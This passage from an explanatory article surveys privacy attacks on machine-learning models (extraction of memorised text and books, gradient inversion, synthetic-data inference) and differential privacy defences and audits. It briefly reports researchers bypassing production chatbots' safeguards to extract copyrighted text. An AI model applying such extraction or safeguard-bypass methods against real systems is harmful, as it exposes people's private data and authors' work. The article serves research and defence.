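A membership test shows only that a record was in the training data. Other attacks recover what the record contained, and researchers loosely call several of them "reconstruction". Extraction gets a generative model to output passages of its training text. Some attacks recover training records from a model's parameters or from the updates that devices send during training. Attacks on synthetic data use an artificial table to infer a secret field about real people, even if no row describes any of them.

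### How models come to repeat their training text

A language model has memorised a passage if training on that passage made it unusually probable. A model can predict much of a typical text from patterns that many documents share, but it can assign a high probability to a phone number only by storing it. Each additional copy of the number in the training data raises that probability further, and a model with more parameters can store more such details.

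*The Secret Sharer* (2018) tested models for memorisation by planting random sequences, called canaries, in their training data. It ranked each canary, by the probability the model gave it, among all the sequences that could have been planted instead. A canary's exposure is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible sequences minus the base-2 logarithm of its rank. A ten-digit number that ranks first out of ten billion has an exposure of about 33. An unplanted number would reach an exposure of 10 only about once in a thousand cases.

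Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, recovered training text from GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. They generated many samples and selected those whose probability under GPT-2 was unusually high compared with a second measure, such as their probability under another model. Of 1,800 candidates, over 600 were verbatim copies of training text. GPT-2 had memorised this text even though it hardly overfitted, with an average loss on training data only about 10% below its loss on new text. One of the copies gave a person's name, address, email address, phone number and fax number. The person had posted these details publicly as the contact for a software project, but the model could repeat them in any context.

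In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested memorisation more systematically by giving a model the beginning of a training passage and checking whether its most likely continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly. By this test, GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. On a sample that deliberately over-represented repeated passages, a tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages reproduced by 19 percentage points. The share also rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of times a passage appeared in the training data.

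The result depends heavily on how much of the passage the attacker already has. On the same kind of sample, the 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. A wide range is to be expected because the models, data and prompts all differ.

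### Copying or predicting

When a model correctly continues a passage for a few tokens, it may be predicting the text rather than recalling it from training. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia passages in the training data of OLMo 2 32B with passages from articles dated after its training. The model correctly continued 7.5% of the training passages for 10 tokens, compared with an estimated 1.8% of the unseen passages. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the second figure came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

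This comparison splits the texts by date, as did the membership tests that Meeus and colleagues criticised. The split matters less here because an article's approximate date is not enough to predict its next 50 tokens. A 50-token match is therefore good evidence of memorisation, unless the prompt contained the text.

### Whole books from open and commercial models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models whose parameters anyone can download on 200 books, half chosen at random and half by hand. For each 100-token passage, they calculated the probability that a model given the first 50 tokens would output exactly the next 50. This is a product of 50 probabilities, so even 90% for every token gives only 0.5%. They counted a passage as extractable if the probability was at least 0.1%, or about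 one try in a thousand. In a novel published after Meta's Llama 3.1 was trained, only the copyright notice and popular quotations reached a trillionth of that threshold.

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the collection, but individual books varied enormously.

| Book | Share of text extractable from Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 96% |
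| *The Alchemist* | 49% |
| *Beloved* | 12.5% |
| *Sandman Slim* | under 0.4% |

Starting from the first few words of *Harry Potter*, the researchers regenerated the whole book almost exactly. A developer could truthfully report an extraction rate below 1% for a model that contains an entire novel. Model size does not explain all the variation, since two other models of about 70 billion parameters yielded only 4% and 6% of *The Alchemist*.

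Text that a model has memorised can still be very hard to extract. The 2026 study by Cooper and colleagues counted a passage of *The Da Vinci Code* as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any original passage in a later book by the same author. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of the novel, but an attacker with 100,000 tries per passage could expect to extract only 12.3% word for word. At a thousand tries per second, a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to appear. More context can make such passages easier to extract. The extractable share of *Beloved* rose from 12.5% with 50 tokens of context to nearly 80% with 800.

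Companies train their chatbots to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and they may also filter the output. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), by Nasr and colleagues, described a way to make ChatGPT abandon its conversational style and output training data at 150 times the normal rate. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues extracted long stretches of books from four commercial models, as reported in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). Counting only near-exact blocks of at least 100 words, they recovered 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. A direct request was enough for Gemini and Grok, but the researchers had to bypass the safeguards of the other two.

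These percentages are not a ranking of the companies, because each comes from a single run and the settings differed between models. The researchers mostly chose books that Llama was known to have memorised, but most runs still recovered 10% or less.

### Personal details and ordinary use

Most people's contact details, unlike popular books, do not appear many times in training data. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested whether Pythia models would reproduce 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from their training data. Given the text preceding each one, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced 13.6% of them exactly, and the 160-million-parameter model reproduced 2.7%.

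*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports an attack that works without the text preceding the extracted data in the training document. This matters because an attacker who has that text may well have the rest of the document too. The researchers sent GPT-J 5,000 prompts that contained no information about anyone, and the replies included 374 different email addresses from the Enron emails in its training data. They checked each address against that data, because a model can easily generate a fake one that looks real.

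Ordinary users may also receive memorised text without trying. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, searched the complete training data of three open models for matches of at least 50 tokens with the models' outputs. When the prompts were everyday sentences, under 1% of outputs contained a match, compared with 9% to 14% when the prompts were the openings of training documents. With no prompt, OLMo 3 32B produced a match in 41% of outputs, mostly code and coding exercises. None of these models had been trained as a chatbot, so the rates may differ for the assistants that most people use.

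### Solving for one missing record

An attacker can recover a training record from a classifier's parameters, even though classifiers do not output text. Balle and colleagues showed that an attacker who has every training record except one can calculate the missing one directly if the model is simple.

Suppose the town's clinic publishes a logistic regression that predicts long hospital stays from age and number of medicines. A patient's error is the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for a long stay and 0 otherwise. At the best fit, the property that Kasiviswanathan and colleagues exploited makes three sums over all 1,000 patients equal zero: the errors, the errors times age, and the errors times the number of medicines. An attacker who has every record except Anna's can work out what the other 999 patients contribute to each sum. If they contribute 0.7, 17.5 and 2.8, Anna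 must contribute −0.7, −17.5 and −2.8. Dividing the last two by the first gives her age as 25 and her number of medicines as four. The model predicts a 30% chance of a long stay for such a patient, so Anna's error of −0.7 means she had one.

Neural networks have no such formula. Balle and colleagues instead trained many shadow models on the known records, each with a different extra record, and trained a second network to work out the extra record from a model's parameters. They recovered images this way from classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs. The attack needs the model's exact parameters, and it becomes harder if the attacker doesn't know the random numbers from which training started. Few real attackers hold all the other records, so the experiment is most useful to a developer, who has them and can test what a model stores about one person.

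Haim, Vardi and colleagues showed in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022) that an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training data without already having any of the records. When certain networks train long enough to classify all their examples correctly, their parameters approach a weighted sum of terms, each depending on one training example. The attacker searches for images and weights whose terms add up to the published parameters. The attack recovered a substantial share of the training images from small networks that sorted pictures into two classes. It cannot recover examples far from the boundary between the classes, because they have no weight in the sum. The theory does not cover networks whose training stopped early.

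### Gradients in federated learning

In federated learning, hospitals or phones train a shared model without sending their records to the central server. Each one calculates how the parameters should change to fit its own data better, and sends only this change, called a gradient. OpenDP's *Privacy Attacks Repository* lists at least eight papers on recovering the data from these gradients.

The calculation that exposed Anna works here too, and the server doesn't need the other records. If a hospital sends the gradient for her record alone, the server receives −0.7, −17.5 and −2.8 directly. Geiping and colleagues proved in *Inverting Gradients* (2020) that the same division recovers the input to any fully connected layer, in which every unit receives every input value. For other networks, the server can start with a random image and adjust it until its gradient matches the one received, a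 method Geiping and colleagues used to recover recognisable high-resolution photographs.

Combining patients' gradients makes the attack harder. Suppose the hospital adds Bert's gradient to Anna's. Bert is 80 and takes ten medicines, and the model's error on his record is −0.08. Division now gives an age of 31 and 4.6 medicines. This matches neither patient, but it is much closer to Anna because the model fits her record worse. In a larger network, some units may respond to only one of the patients and still reveal that patient's record, though this becomes less likely as the batch grows. The attack is also harder if the hospital takes several training steps before sending anything, or if encryption lets the server see only the sum of many hospitals' updates.

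None of these conditions guarantees safety. In *SPEAR* (2024), Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues exactly recovered batches of up to about 25 images from fully connected networks. In *Robbing the Fed* (2021), Fowl and colleagues considered a dishonest server that changes the model before sending it out, so that different units respond to different records. The server could then copy individual records out of large batches.

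### Synthetic records that match nobody

A health department might publish artificial survey rows instead of real ones. To be useful, the artificial rows have to give nearly the same statistics as the real ones, and those statistics can reveal information about the people surveyed. Suppose 4% of the artificial male smokers under 40 have a cancer diagnosis. If an attacker knows that 25 men in the real survey fit that description, about one of them must have a diagnosis. Dinur and Nissim's attacker used approximate equations like this one, and a large artificial table supplies thousands of them.

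Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher (2023) turned this into an attack in *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data*. The attacker has the synthetic data and every real person's record except for one yes-or-no field, but does not need to know how the generator works. Linear programming then finds the values of that field that best fit the equations. Before generating the data, the researchers replaced the target's true value with a coin flip, so nobody could infer the value from general patterns and the baseline was exactly 50%.

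They drew samples of 1,000 real records from a US census survey and from a log of fire-service calls. The table gives the attack's accuracy against RAP, a generator that adjusts artificial records until their statistics match those of the real records.

| Synthetic records released | Census survey | Fire-service calls |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.4% | 54.8% |
| 1,000 | 72.2% | 73.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 87.4% | 94.8% |

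Extra artificial rows contain no new facts about anyone, but they let the attacker estimate the generator's statistics more precisely. A test on a small sample can therefore make a large release look much safer than it is. Checking that no artificial row closely resembles a real one is also not enough, because the attack doesn't depend on close matches. The attack was up to 9.6 points more accurate than earlier ones, including one that looks for the nearest artificial row.

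Another generator, CTGAN, kept the attack's accuracy close to 50%, but its tables were too inaccurate for most research. Without differential privacy, no generator in the study kept both the average error in its tables below 20% and the best attack's accuracy below 60%. A differentially private version of RAP with ε = 10 reduced the attack's accuracy on the census survey to about chance, but increased the errors in its tables. At ε = 100, it balanced accuracy and protection better than the ordinary generators on the census survey, but not on the fire data. The evidence for that protection comes from the tests rather than the formal guarantee.

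The attacker must know all the other columns for all 1,000 people. But Annamalai and colleagues argue that agencies often publish several versions of the same data, so one release can supply the columns needed to attack another.

### Removing duplicates, refusing and filtering

Developers can reduce extraction without differential privacy by removing repeated text before training. This works best on the most widely copied passages, which are also the easiest to extract. But Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 had memorised text that appeared on only one page, even though OpenAI had removed duplicate pages from its training data. OpenAI had trained the model on the data about 12 times, so training repeated even the pages that had no duplicates. Barmina and colleagues also found long matches with text that occurs only once in the training data. When prompted with the opening of a training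 document, one 7-billion-parameter model produced such matches in about 5% of its outputs.

Removing personal details before training protects any details the software recognises. Subramani and colleagues strongly recommend it, and their tool finds email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which have standard formats. Such a tool would miss a sentence about Anna's ten days in hospital, because sentences like that have no standard format.

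Training a model to refuse makes accidental copying less likely but leaves the memorised text in its parameters. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) showed this by fine-tuning models on novels. The fine-tuned models reproduced from 2.5 to more than 15 times as much of the test books as the standard GPT-4o chatbot. For 51 of the 81 books, the models were fine-tuned only on novels by Haruki Murakami, so the fine-tuning could not have supplied the other authors' text. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) argues that fine-tuning could plausibly reveal huge amounts of undiscovered memorisation in the leading models.

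A filter can compare each output with the training data and block exact copies. This stops users from receiving a memorised page by accident, but a copy with a few words changed can get through. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives developers a way to estimate, with little computation, how likely such near-copies are. A filter gives no protection if people can download the model and run it without one. Carlini and colleagues suggested limiting the length of prompts, which would block attacks that need a long extract. However, Ahmed and colleagues gave the model no more than the first few sentences of each book to start from.

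A filter that stops a model from outputting its training data can create a new leak. If someone gets the model to repeat a chosen text and sees the filter block it, they learn that the text was in the training data. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2024), Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues used this weakness to recover secret cryptographic keys from training data, including keys that the model had not memorised.

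## Training models with differential privacy: guarantees and measured leakage

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) limits how much a model can learn from one person's record. In each training step, it caps how much any record can change the model, then adds random noise to mask that change. Removing duplicates and filtering outputs make copying rarer, but neither sets such a limit.

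### One training step, with numbers

Ordinary training takes a batch of records, calculates a gradient for each, and moves the parameters a little way against the average gradient. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, describe the private version, which goes as follows:

1. Put each record in the batch with probability q, independently of the others.
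2. Calculate each record's gradient and, if it is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C. This is called clipping.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of σC to every coordinate of the sum.
4. Divide by the expected batch size and update the parameters.
5. After T steps, add up the privacy losses.

Suppose the town's clinic trains its model of long hospital stays this way on 1,000 patients, with q = 0.1, C = 1 and σ = 1. Anna's gradient is −0.7, −17.5 and −2.8. Its length is 17.7, so clipping divides each number by 17.7. Clipping alone doesn't hide her age, because dividing the second number by the first still gives 25. But it keeps her from changing the sum by more than 1, so noise of about that size can hide her contribution.

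| | Constant | Age | Medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's clipped gradient | −0.04 | −0.99 | −0.16 |
| Sum for a batch of 100, including Anna | −0.6 | −30.0 | −3.3 |
| Noise | +0.8 | −1.3 | +0.4 |
| Noisy sum | 0.2 | −31.3 | −2.9 |
| Divided by 100 | 0.002 | −0.313 | −0.029 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, the coefficient for age rises by 0.031. Without Anna, the sum for age would have been −29.0, and nobody who sees −31.3 can tell which of the two it came from. The noise hardly affects the update for age, on which the batch largely agrees, but it reverses the much weaker update for the constant. (A real developer would first rescale age so that it didn't dominate the other two.)

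Choosing the batch at random adds protection, because an outsider doesn't know whether a given step used Anna's record at all. The total privacy loss is roughly

ε ≈ q√(T ln(1/δ)) / σ.

For 100 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives ε = 3.4. The formula leaves out constants, and exact accounting would give about twice as much, so developers use software to calculate ε. The guarantee covers an attacker who sees every noisy sum. It also covers one who sees only the finished model, because post-processing the noisy sums cannot weaken the guarantee.

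### Why accuracy falls, and how larger batches help

Clipping and noise both reduce accuracy. Before clipping, Anna's gradient was nearly three times as long as Bert's because the model fitted her data so badly. Clipping makes the two gradients the same length, so the model learns less from the unusual cases where its errors are largest. Noise is a bigger problem for large models because it affects every parameter.

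Google's language model VaultGemma has a billion parameters, and its developers used σ = 0.61. If C is 1, the noise added in one step has a total length of about 0.61 × √1,000,000,000, or roughly 19,000. The clipped gradients from a batch of 1,000 texts could add up to a length of at most 1,000, far less than the noise. VaultGemma's batches contained about 518,000 texts, which raises that limit to about 518,000.

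A larger batch also uses each record more often, which weakens the privacy guarantee. But if the dataset is so large that any one record is rarely used, a small increase in σ makes up for this, and the noise per record still falls. A developer can therefore recover some of the lost accuracy by using more computation to train with larger batches. Sinha and McKenna (2025) report in Google's blog post *VaultGemma* that, for a given amount of computation, the best private model is much smaller than the best ordinary one and is trained with much larger batches. Allowing a higher ε brings diminishing returns unless the developer also adds data or computation.

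Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle measured how differential privacy affects the accuracy of a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten classes. Accuracy was 93.9% without differential privacy, 91.3% at ε = 100, 89.1% at ε = 10 and 61.9% at ε = 1. They trained only the last layer privately, on top of a network already trained on other pictures, which is easier than private training from scratch.

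### VaultGemma

Google trained VaultGemma from scratch with DP-SGD and released it in September 2025. At the time, it was the largest open language model trained entirely with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (2025), the model's technical report, gives a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips and processed about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes through a dataset of 13 trillion.

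The unit of privacy is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google cut long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. If Anna's phone number is a random ten-digit number that appears in only one sequence, an attacker who knows nothing about it has less than one chance in a billion of guessing it with the model's help. However, the training data could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit. For a sequence that appears seven times, group privacy gives only ε = 14. Sinha and McKenna say that protecting each user would be better where developers know which data belong to whom, though this is seldom possible with web pages.

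δ should be far smaller than one over the number of sequences, but here it is slightly larger, since thirteen trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences. The noise in DP-SGD also satisfies the definition with a much smaller δ at a larger ε, but the published ε and δ don't show this.

Google tested memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it continued with the next 50. It found no exact copies and no near-copies (differing by at most 10%). Every ordinary Gemma model had memorised some text, though newer ones had memorised less. Finding no copies in a million samples is still consistent with a true rate of up to about three in a million, which would be tens of thousands of sequences in the whole dataset. The guarantee is therefore better evidence than the test for text that appears in only one sequence, but it is weak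 for repeated text, where the test is more useful.

The technical report compares VaultGemma with a newer, ordinary Gemma model of the same size and with GPT-2, released in 2019. The scores are percentages.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
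| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. This is roughly right for these tests, although GPT-2 scores well above VaultGemma on HellaSwag. Privacy may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used Gemma 2's older design and training recipe.

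### Rare facts and false ones

If differential privacy prevents a model from learning a person's phone number from one document, it also prevents the model from learning a rare side effect of a drug from one document. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found that models trained this way often generate false information in place of facts they failed to learn.

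They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles that it had not seen before. The unit of privacy was a sequence of 512 tokens. They then asked the model to write articles on some of the same topics. Another language model split each generated article into claims and checked them against the real article. The table gives the average percentage of claims that passed.

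| Fine-tuning | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |

Most of the AI topics did not exist when GPT-J was first trained, so it could learn about them only from the new articles. At ε = 8 it apparently learned nothing about them. Human raters found a larger difference between the models than the automatic check did. In the better articles on AI, they judged that the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims but only 32% of the claims made by the model trained with ε = 16.

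Further experiments varied how often a fact appeared in the training data. A private model learned a fact only if it appeared several times, and at stricter privacy settings it failed to learn even the most frequent facts tested. VaultGemma also produced more false statements than the ordinary Gemma models. Standard measures can fail to detect this problem, because the private versions of GPT-J were often better on average than the ordinary versions at predicting an article's text, yet got more of its facts wrong.

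GPT-J is six times the size of VaultGemma, but it was trained privately only during fine-tuning. Google has also moved towards private fine-tuning. In a June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) presented a way for companies to fine-tune Gemma models privately on their own data. Private fine-tuning takes far less computation than private training from scratch, but doesn't protect the original model's training data.

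### The soybean challenge

In 2025 NIST invited outside teams to attack models trained on genetic data. The data came from soybeans, so no human genomes were at risk. Each record had 125,767 genetic variants, and the models used them to predict which of four colours a plant's seed coat would be. Four clients each trained models on their own records, as hospitals might in federated learning. The organisers provided three versions of each client's model: one without differential privacy, one with ε = 200 and one with ε = 10.

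The attacker acted as a dishonest central server that could query the clients' models and had one client's help. For each of 73 records, the attacker had to identify which client, if any, had trained on it. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (de Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) describes the attack that did best on the first two versions. The attack runs seven simple membership tests, then uses the helpful client's records to train another program that combines the test results with the model's loss.

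The table gives the attack's accuracy on the 73 records. The next two columns show the share of one client's 13 training records that two attacks identified at a false positive rate of at most 1%. The simpler attack is a version of LiRA without shadow models. The last column shows how well such models predicted seed colour in a separate simulation.

| Privacy | Attack accuracy (chance: about 26%) | Members caught, combined attack | Members caught, simpler attack | Accuracy on seed colour (chance: about 25%) |
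|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 46% | 92% | about 93% |
| ε = 200 | 38% | 31% | 0% | 80–85% |
| ε = 10 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 16–47% |

At ε = 10, both attacks failed, but in the simulation the models hardly learned the task. A model that has learned almost nothing has little to leak, so this result is weak evidence about whether a useful model could be private. None of the members were detected, but there were only 13, so the true detection rate could be as high as about 20%.

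At ε = 200, the guarantee allows one record to change the odds by a factor of e²⁰⁰, a number with 87 digits. The noise still cut the attack's accuracy by more than a quarter and left a usable model, but it did not stop the attack. The combined attack identified 4 of the 13 members, while a tester who tried only the simpler attack would have found no leak.

The clients had few records and trained on them for 100 passes, which encourages overfitting and so helps the attacker. A hospital with many thousands of patients could probably get better accuracy and better privacy, for the same reason that larger batches helped VaultGemma.

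### Picking the right record out of ten

Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle studied how well DP-SGD protects a record's content, as opposed to its membership in the training set. Their attacker has every advantage the guarantee allows for. It knows all the other records, sees every noisy sum, and has a list of ten candidates for the missing record.

The attack subtracts the known records' clipped gradients from each noisy sum, leaving the missing record's gradient plus noise. The attacker then calculates the gradient each candidate record would have produced and scores the candidate by how well that gradient lines up with the remainder. One step reveals little, but over many steps the true candidate's score tends to rise above the others.

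They also proved a limit on all such attacks. An attacker who guesses without seeing the training is right one time in ten. The limit is the highest probability that any event with a one-in-ten chance can reach once the missing record takes part in training. If every step uses all the records, this is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1/10) + √T/σ),

which has the same form as Azize and Basu's formula for published averages, with √T/σ as the strength of the signal. Replacing 1/10 with a false positive rate gives the corresponding limit for membership inference. The table compares these limits with the ones that follow from ε alone, for δ = 10⁻⁵.

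| ε | Members caught at 0.1% FPR: limit from ε alone | Limit for DP-SGD | Right record out of ten: limit from ε alone | Limit for DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.24% | 23% | 16% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 1.5% | 86% | 36% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 7.7% | 99.7% | 65% |

In experiments the attack came close to the limit, so the limit can't be much higher than necessary. At ε = 8, DP-SGD provably protects far better than the usual reading of ε suggests. Still, a 7.7% chance of being identified is not negligible for a patient at an HIV clinic.

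Two training runs with the same ε can also carry different risks. At ε = 4, the limit on an attacker's chance of picking the right record was about 20% when each step used 1% of the records, and about 35% when it used 99%. The attack succeeded about 15% and 32% of the time, respectively. A developer who is mainly worried about reconstruction could therefore choose the settings with the lower limit without raising ε. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) gives a procedure for calculating how much noise DP-SGD needs to guarantee a chosen reconstruction error.

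Attackers with less information do much worse. Balle and colleagues' method for reconstructing an image from the finished model failed at every reasonable privacy setting. An attacker who saw every noisy sum but had no list of candidates began to succeed only at an ε between 100 and 1,000 for handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 for small colour photographs.

### Is a large ε worth anything?

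These results underlie a long-running disagreement about whether a large ε protects privacy in practice. Many developers choose an ε so large that the standard bound on membership inference rules out almost nothing. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) mentions deployments with ε = 50. Yet known attacks on such models often fail, and defenders of the practice take this as a sign that the protection is real.

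Measured leakage is lower than the guaranteed limit partly because ε alone exaggerates the risk of DP-SGD. A sharper formula gives a much lower limit on membership attacks at ε = 8, but at ε = 50 or 200 it still allows an almost perfect attack if every step uses all the records.

Most attackers also know much less than the guarantee assumes. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) privately fine-tuned Pythia 1B, a small open language model, and attacked it. At ε = 8, an attacker who could only compare the fine-tuned model with the original Pythia had an average AUC of 0.51 to 0.55, close to chance. An attacker who could train a shadow model on similar private data reached 0.73 to 0.78.

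The second pair of figures may be too high, because at ε = 0.1 the same attack reached an AUC of up to 0.80, above the guarantee's limit of about 0.55. Either the test detected some difference other than membership, or the training did not achieve the stated ε. The benchmark's evidence that strong attackers succeed is therefore less reliable than its evidence that weak ones fail.

Defenders also point out that long, rare secrets stay protected even when membership does not. With the DP-SGD settings in the last row of the table, an attacker who saw every training step would have about one chance in 750,000 of guessing a random ten-digit number from a single record. An ε of 8 can be a sensible choice for a developer mainly worried that a chatbot will recite someone's account number, provided the number doesn't appear in many records.

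The case for assuming weak attackers is less convincing. In federated learning the server sees the updates from each round, and anyone can download the original version of an open model to use as a reference. Attacks also improve, as the soybean challenge showed at ε = 200. A company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so the model has to withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet. Differential privacy was meant to replace trust in the failure of known attacks. A developer who calls a model differentially private at an ε of 50, but relies on failed attacks to show that it is safe, still depends on that trust.

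### The most exposed pictures

Failed attacks can also mislead because averages hide the records that are easiest to detect. Aerni and colleagues measured how easy each of 50,000 pictures was to detect, using 20,000 image classifiers trained without any defence on random halves of the set. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA detected 4% of members on average, but detected the most exposed picture 99.9% of the time. The most exposed pictures were mislabelled, ambiguous or odd, such as a boat on land or people labelled as a truck. In a hospital's data, the equivalent might be a patient with a wrong diagnosis or a very rare disease.

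Aerni and colleagues add 500 canaries, pictures chosen to be as exposed as the most exposed real ones. Because training 20,000 models for every test would be impractical, they train 64, each with a random half of the canaries in its training data. The canaries have to suit the defence. Mislabelled pictures work well against most classifiers, but not against a method that learns mainly from unlabelled pictures, so for that method they used pictures from an unrelated collection.

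They then used canaries to test five defences that offer no formal guarantee, each set to classify at least 88% of new pictures correctly. DFKD trains the published model only on synthetic images. The attack identified 72% of its mislabelled canaries, although DFKD had seemed one of the most private defences on average. SELENA trains several models on different parts of the data, then teaches the final model about each picture using only predictions from models that were not trained on it. The attack still identified 53% of mislabelled pictures that had a duplicate in the data, because models trained on the duplicate passed on the wrong label. HAMP disguises how confident the model is. An attack that used only whether the model's predictions were correct identified almost three times as many members as standard LiRA.

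DP-SGD did better than all five other defences, even with too little noise to give a useful guarantee. A model with 88% accuracy had an ε above 3,000, and one with 91% accuracy had an ε above 100 million. The attack identified at least 5.5 times as many canaries in models protected by the other defences as in the DP-SGD model of similar accuracy. HAMP, the best of the five, leaked ten times as much as the DP-SGD model with 88% accuracy and was slightly less accurate. DP-SGD probably leaked less because clipping limits the influence of the unusual records that the other defences leave exposed.

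This is the best evidence for using DP-SGD with a large ε, and it weakens the advice of Jebreel and colleagues to prefer measures against overfitting. RelaxLoss, one of the five defences, is such a measure, and it also failed to protect the canaries. But the tests cover only one dataset of small images, and the attackers saw only the finished models. The results support using DP-SGD as a practical defence when a meaningful ε cannot be achieved, but they do not support telling patients that the model has a privacy guarantee.

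DP-SGD lost its advantage at higher accuracy. DFKD and SELENA reached 92% to 93% accuracy, slightly more than either DP-SGD model. When Aerni and colleagues pushed DP-SGD to about 92%, it too failed to give reasonable protection. They suspect that such accuracy requires memorising some pictures. If so, no defence could reach it and protect those pictures without additional public data.

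## Systems that claim differential privacy and do not deliver it

A developer who claims that a model has ε = 2 usually has a proof about an algorithm. The people in the training data get that protection only if the program that ran matches the algorithm and the definition behind the ε is differential privacy. Researchers have found violations of both conditions, often by attacking the systems.

### Turning an attack into a measurement

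A privacy audit runs a membership attack on a system many times and measures its error rates. Differential privacy requires TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ for every attack, so an attack with known rates shows that

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

Suppose the town's clinic claims ε = 1 for its training program, with a negligible δ. An auditor runs the program 1,000 times on the patient records and 1,000 times on the same records without Anna's. The attack classifies Anna as a member for 150 of the models trained with her record and 20 of those trained without it. The ratio is 7.5, which would imply ε of at least 2.0, but some of the difference could be due to chance. With 95% confidence, the true positive rate is at least 12.8% and the false positive rate is at most 3.1%. These bounds give ε ≥ 1.43, so the clinic's claim is false. The audit would not have contradicted a claim of ε = 2.

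Without the allowance for luck, an attack that flagged one model correctly and none wrongly would imply an infinite ε. The allowance also means that, with 1,000 runs on each side, even an attack that never made a mistake could not prove that ε is above 5.6.

An audit can disprove a claim of differential privacy but can't prove it. The definition covers every pair of neighbouring datasets and every possible attack, while the auditor has tried only one pair and one attack. If the audit finds little leakage, the system may be private, or a different attack or a more unusual record than the one tested may have revealed more.

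### Auditing with a single run

Training a large language model 2,000 times to check its ε is impractical, so *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* tests many records at once. The auditor prepares a set of canaries, flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data, and trains one model. The auditor then guesses the coin flips, and may skip canaries whose scores are unclear. If the claimed ε holds and δ is negligible, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), so too many correct guesses refute the claim. For example, 800 correct guesses out of 1,000 show with 95% confidence that ε is at least 1.25.

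Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski tested their auditing method on an image classifier, using 5,000 canaries. The auditor saw every training step and could insert records with any gradient. The canaries lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 76% at ε = 8.

| ε according to the proof | Lower bound from the audit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 3.5 |

Audits with many training runs have come much closer to the proven values, so most of this gap comes from the single-run method. The gap is wide enough to hide a serious bug. If a developer claimed ε = 4 for training that really had ε = 8, this audit would produce a value of about 3.5, which is below the claimed value and so would not reveal the error. The method is even weaker when the auditor sees only the finished model. *UniAud* (2025) warns that such audits may understate the actual risk.

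Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, explain the gap with three programs that are not private at any ε:

- One picks a person at random and publishes that person's row. The auditor has to guess about many people and has information about only one, so the guesses are right about half the time.
- Another publishes the whole dataset with a probability of, say, 1%, and otherwise publishes nothing. A single run will probably miss the disaster, and the expected accuracy is 50.5%.
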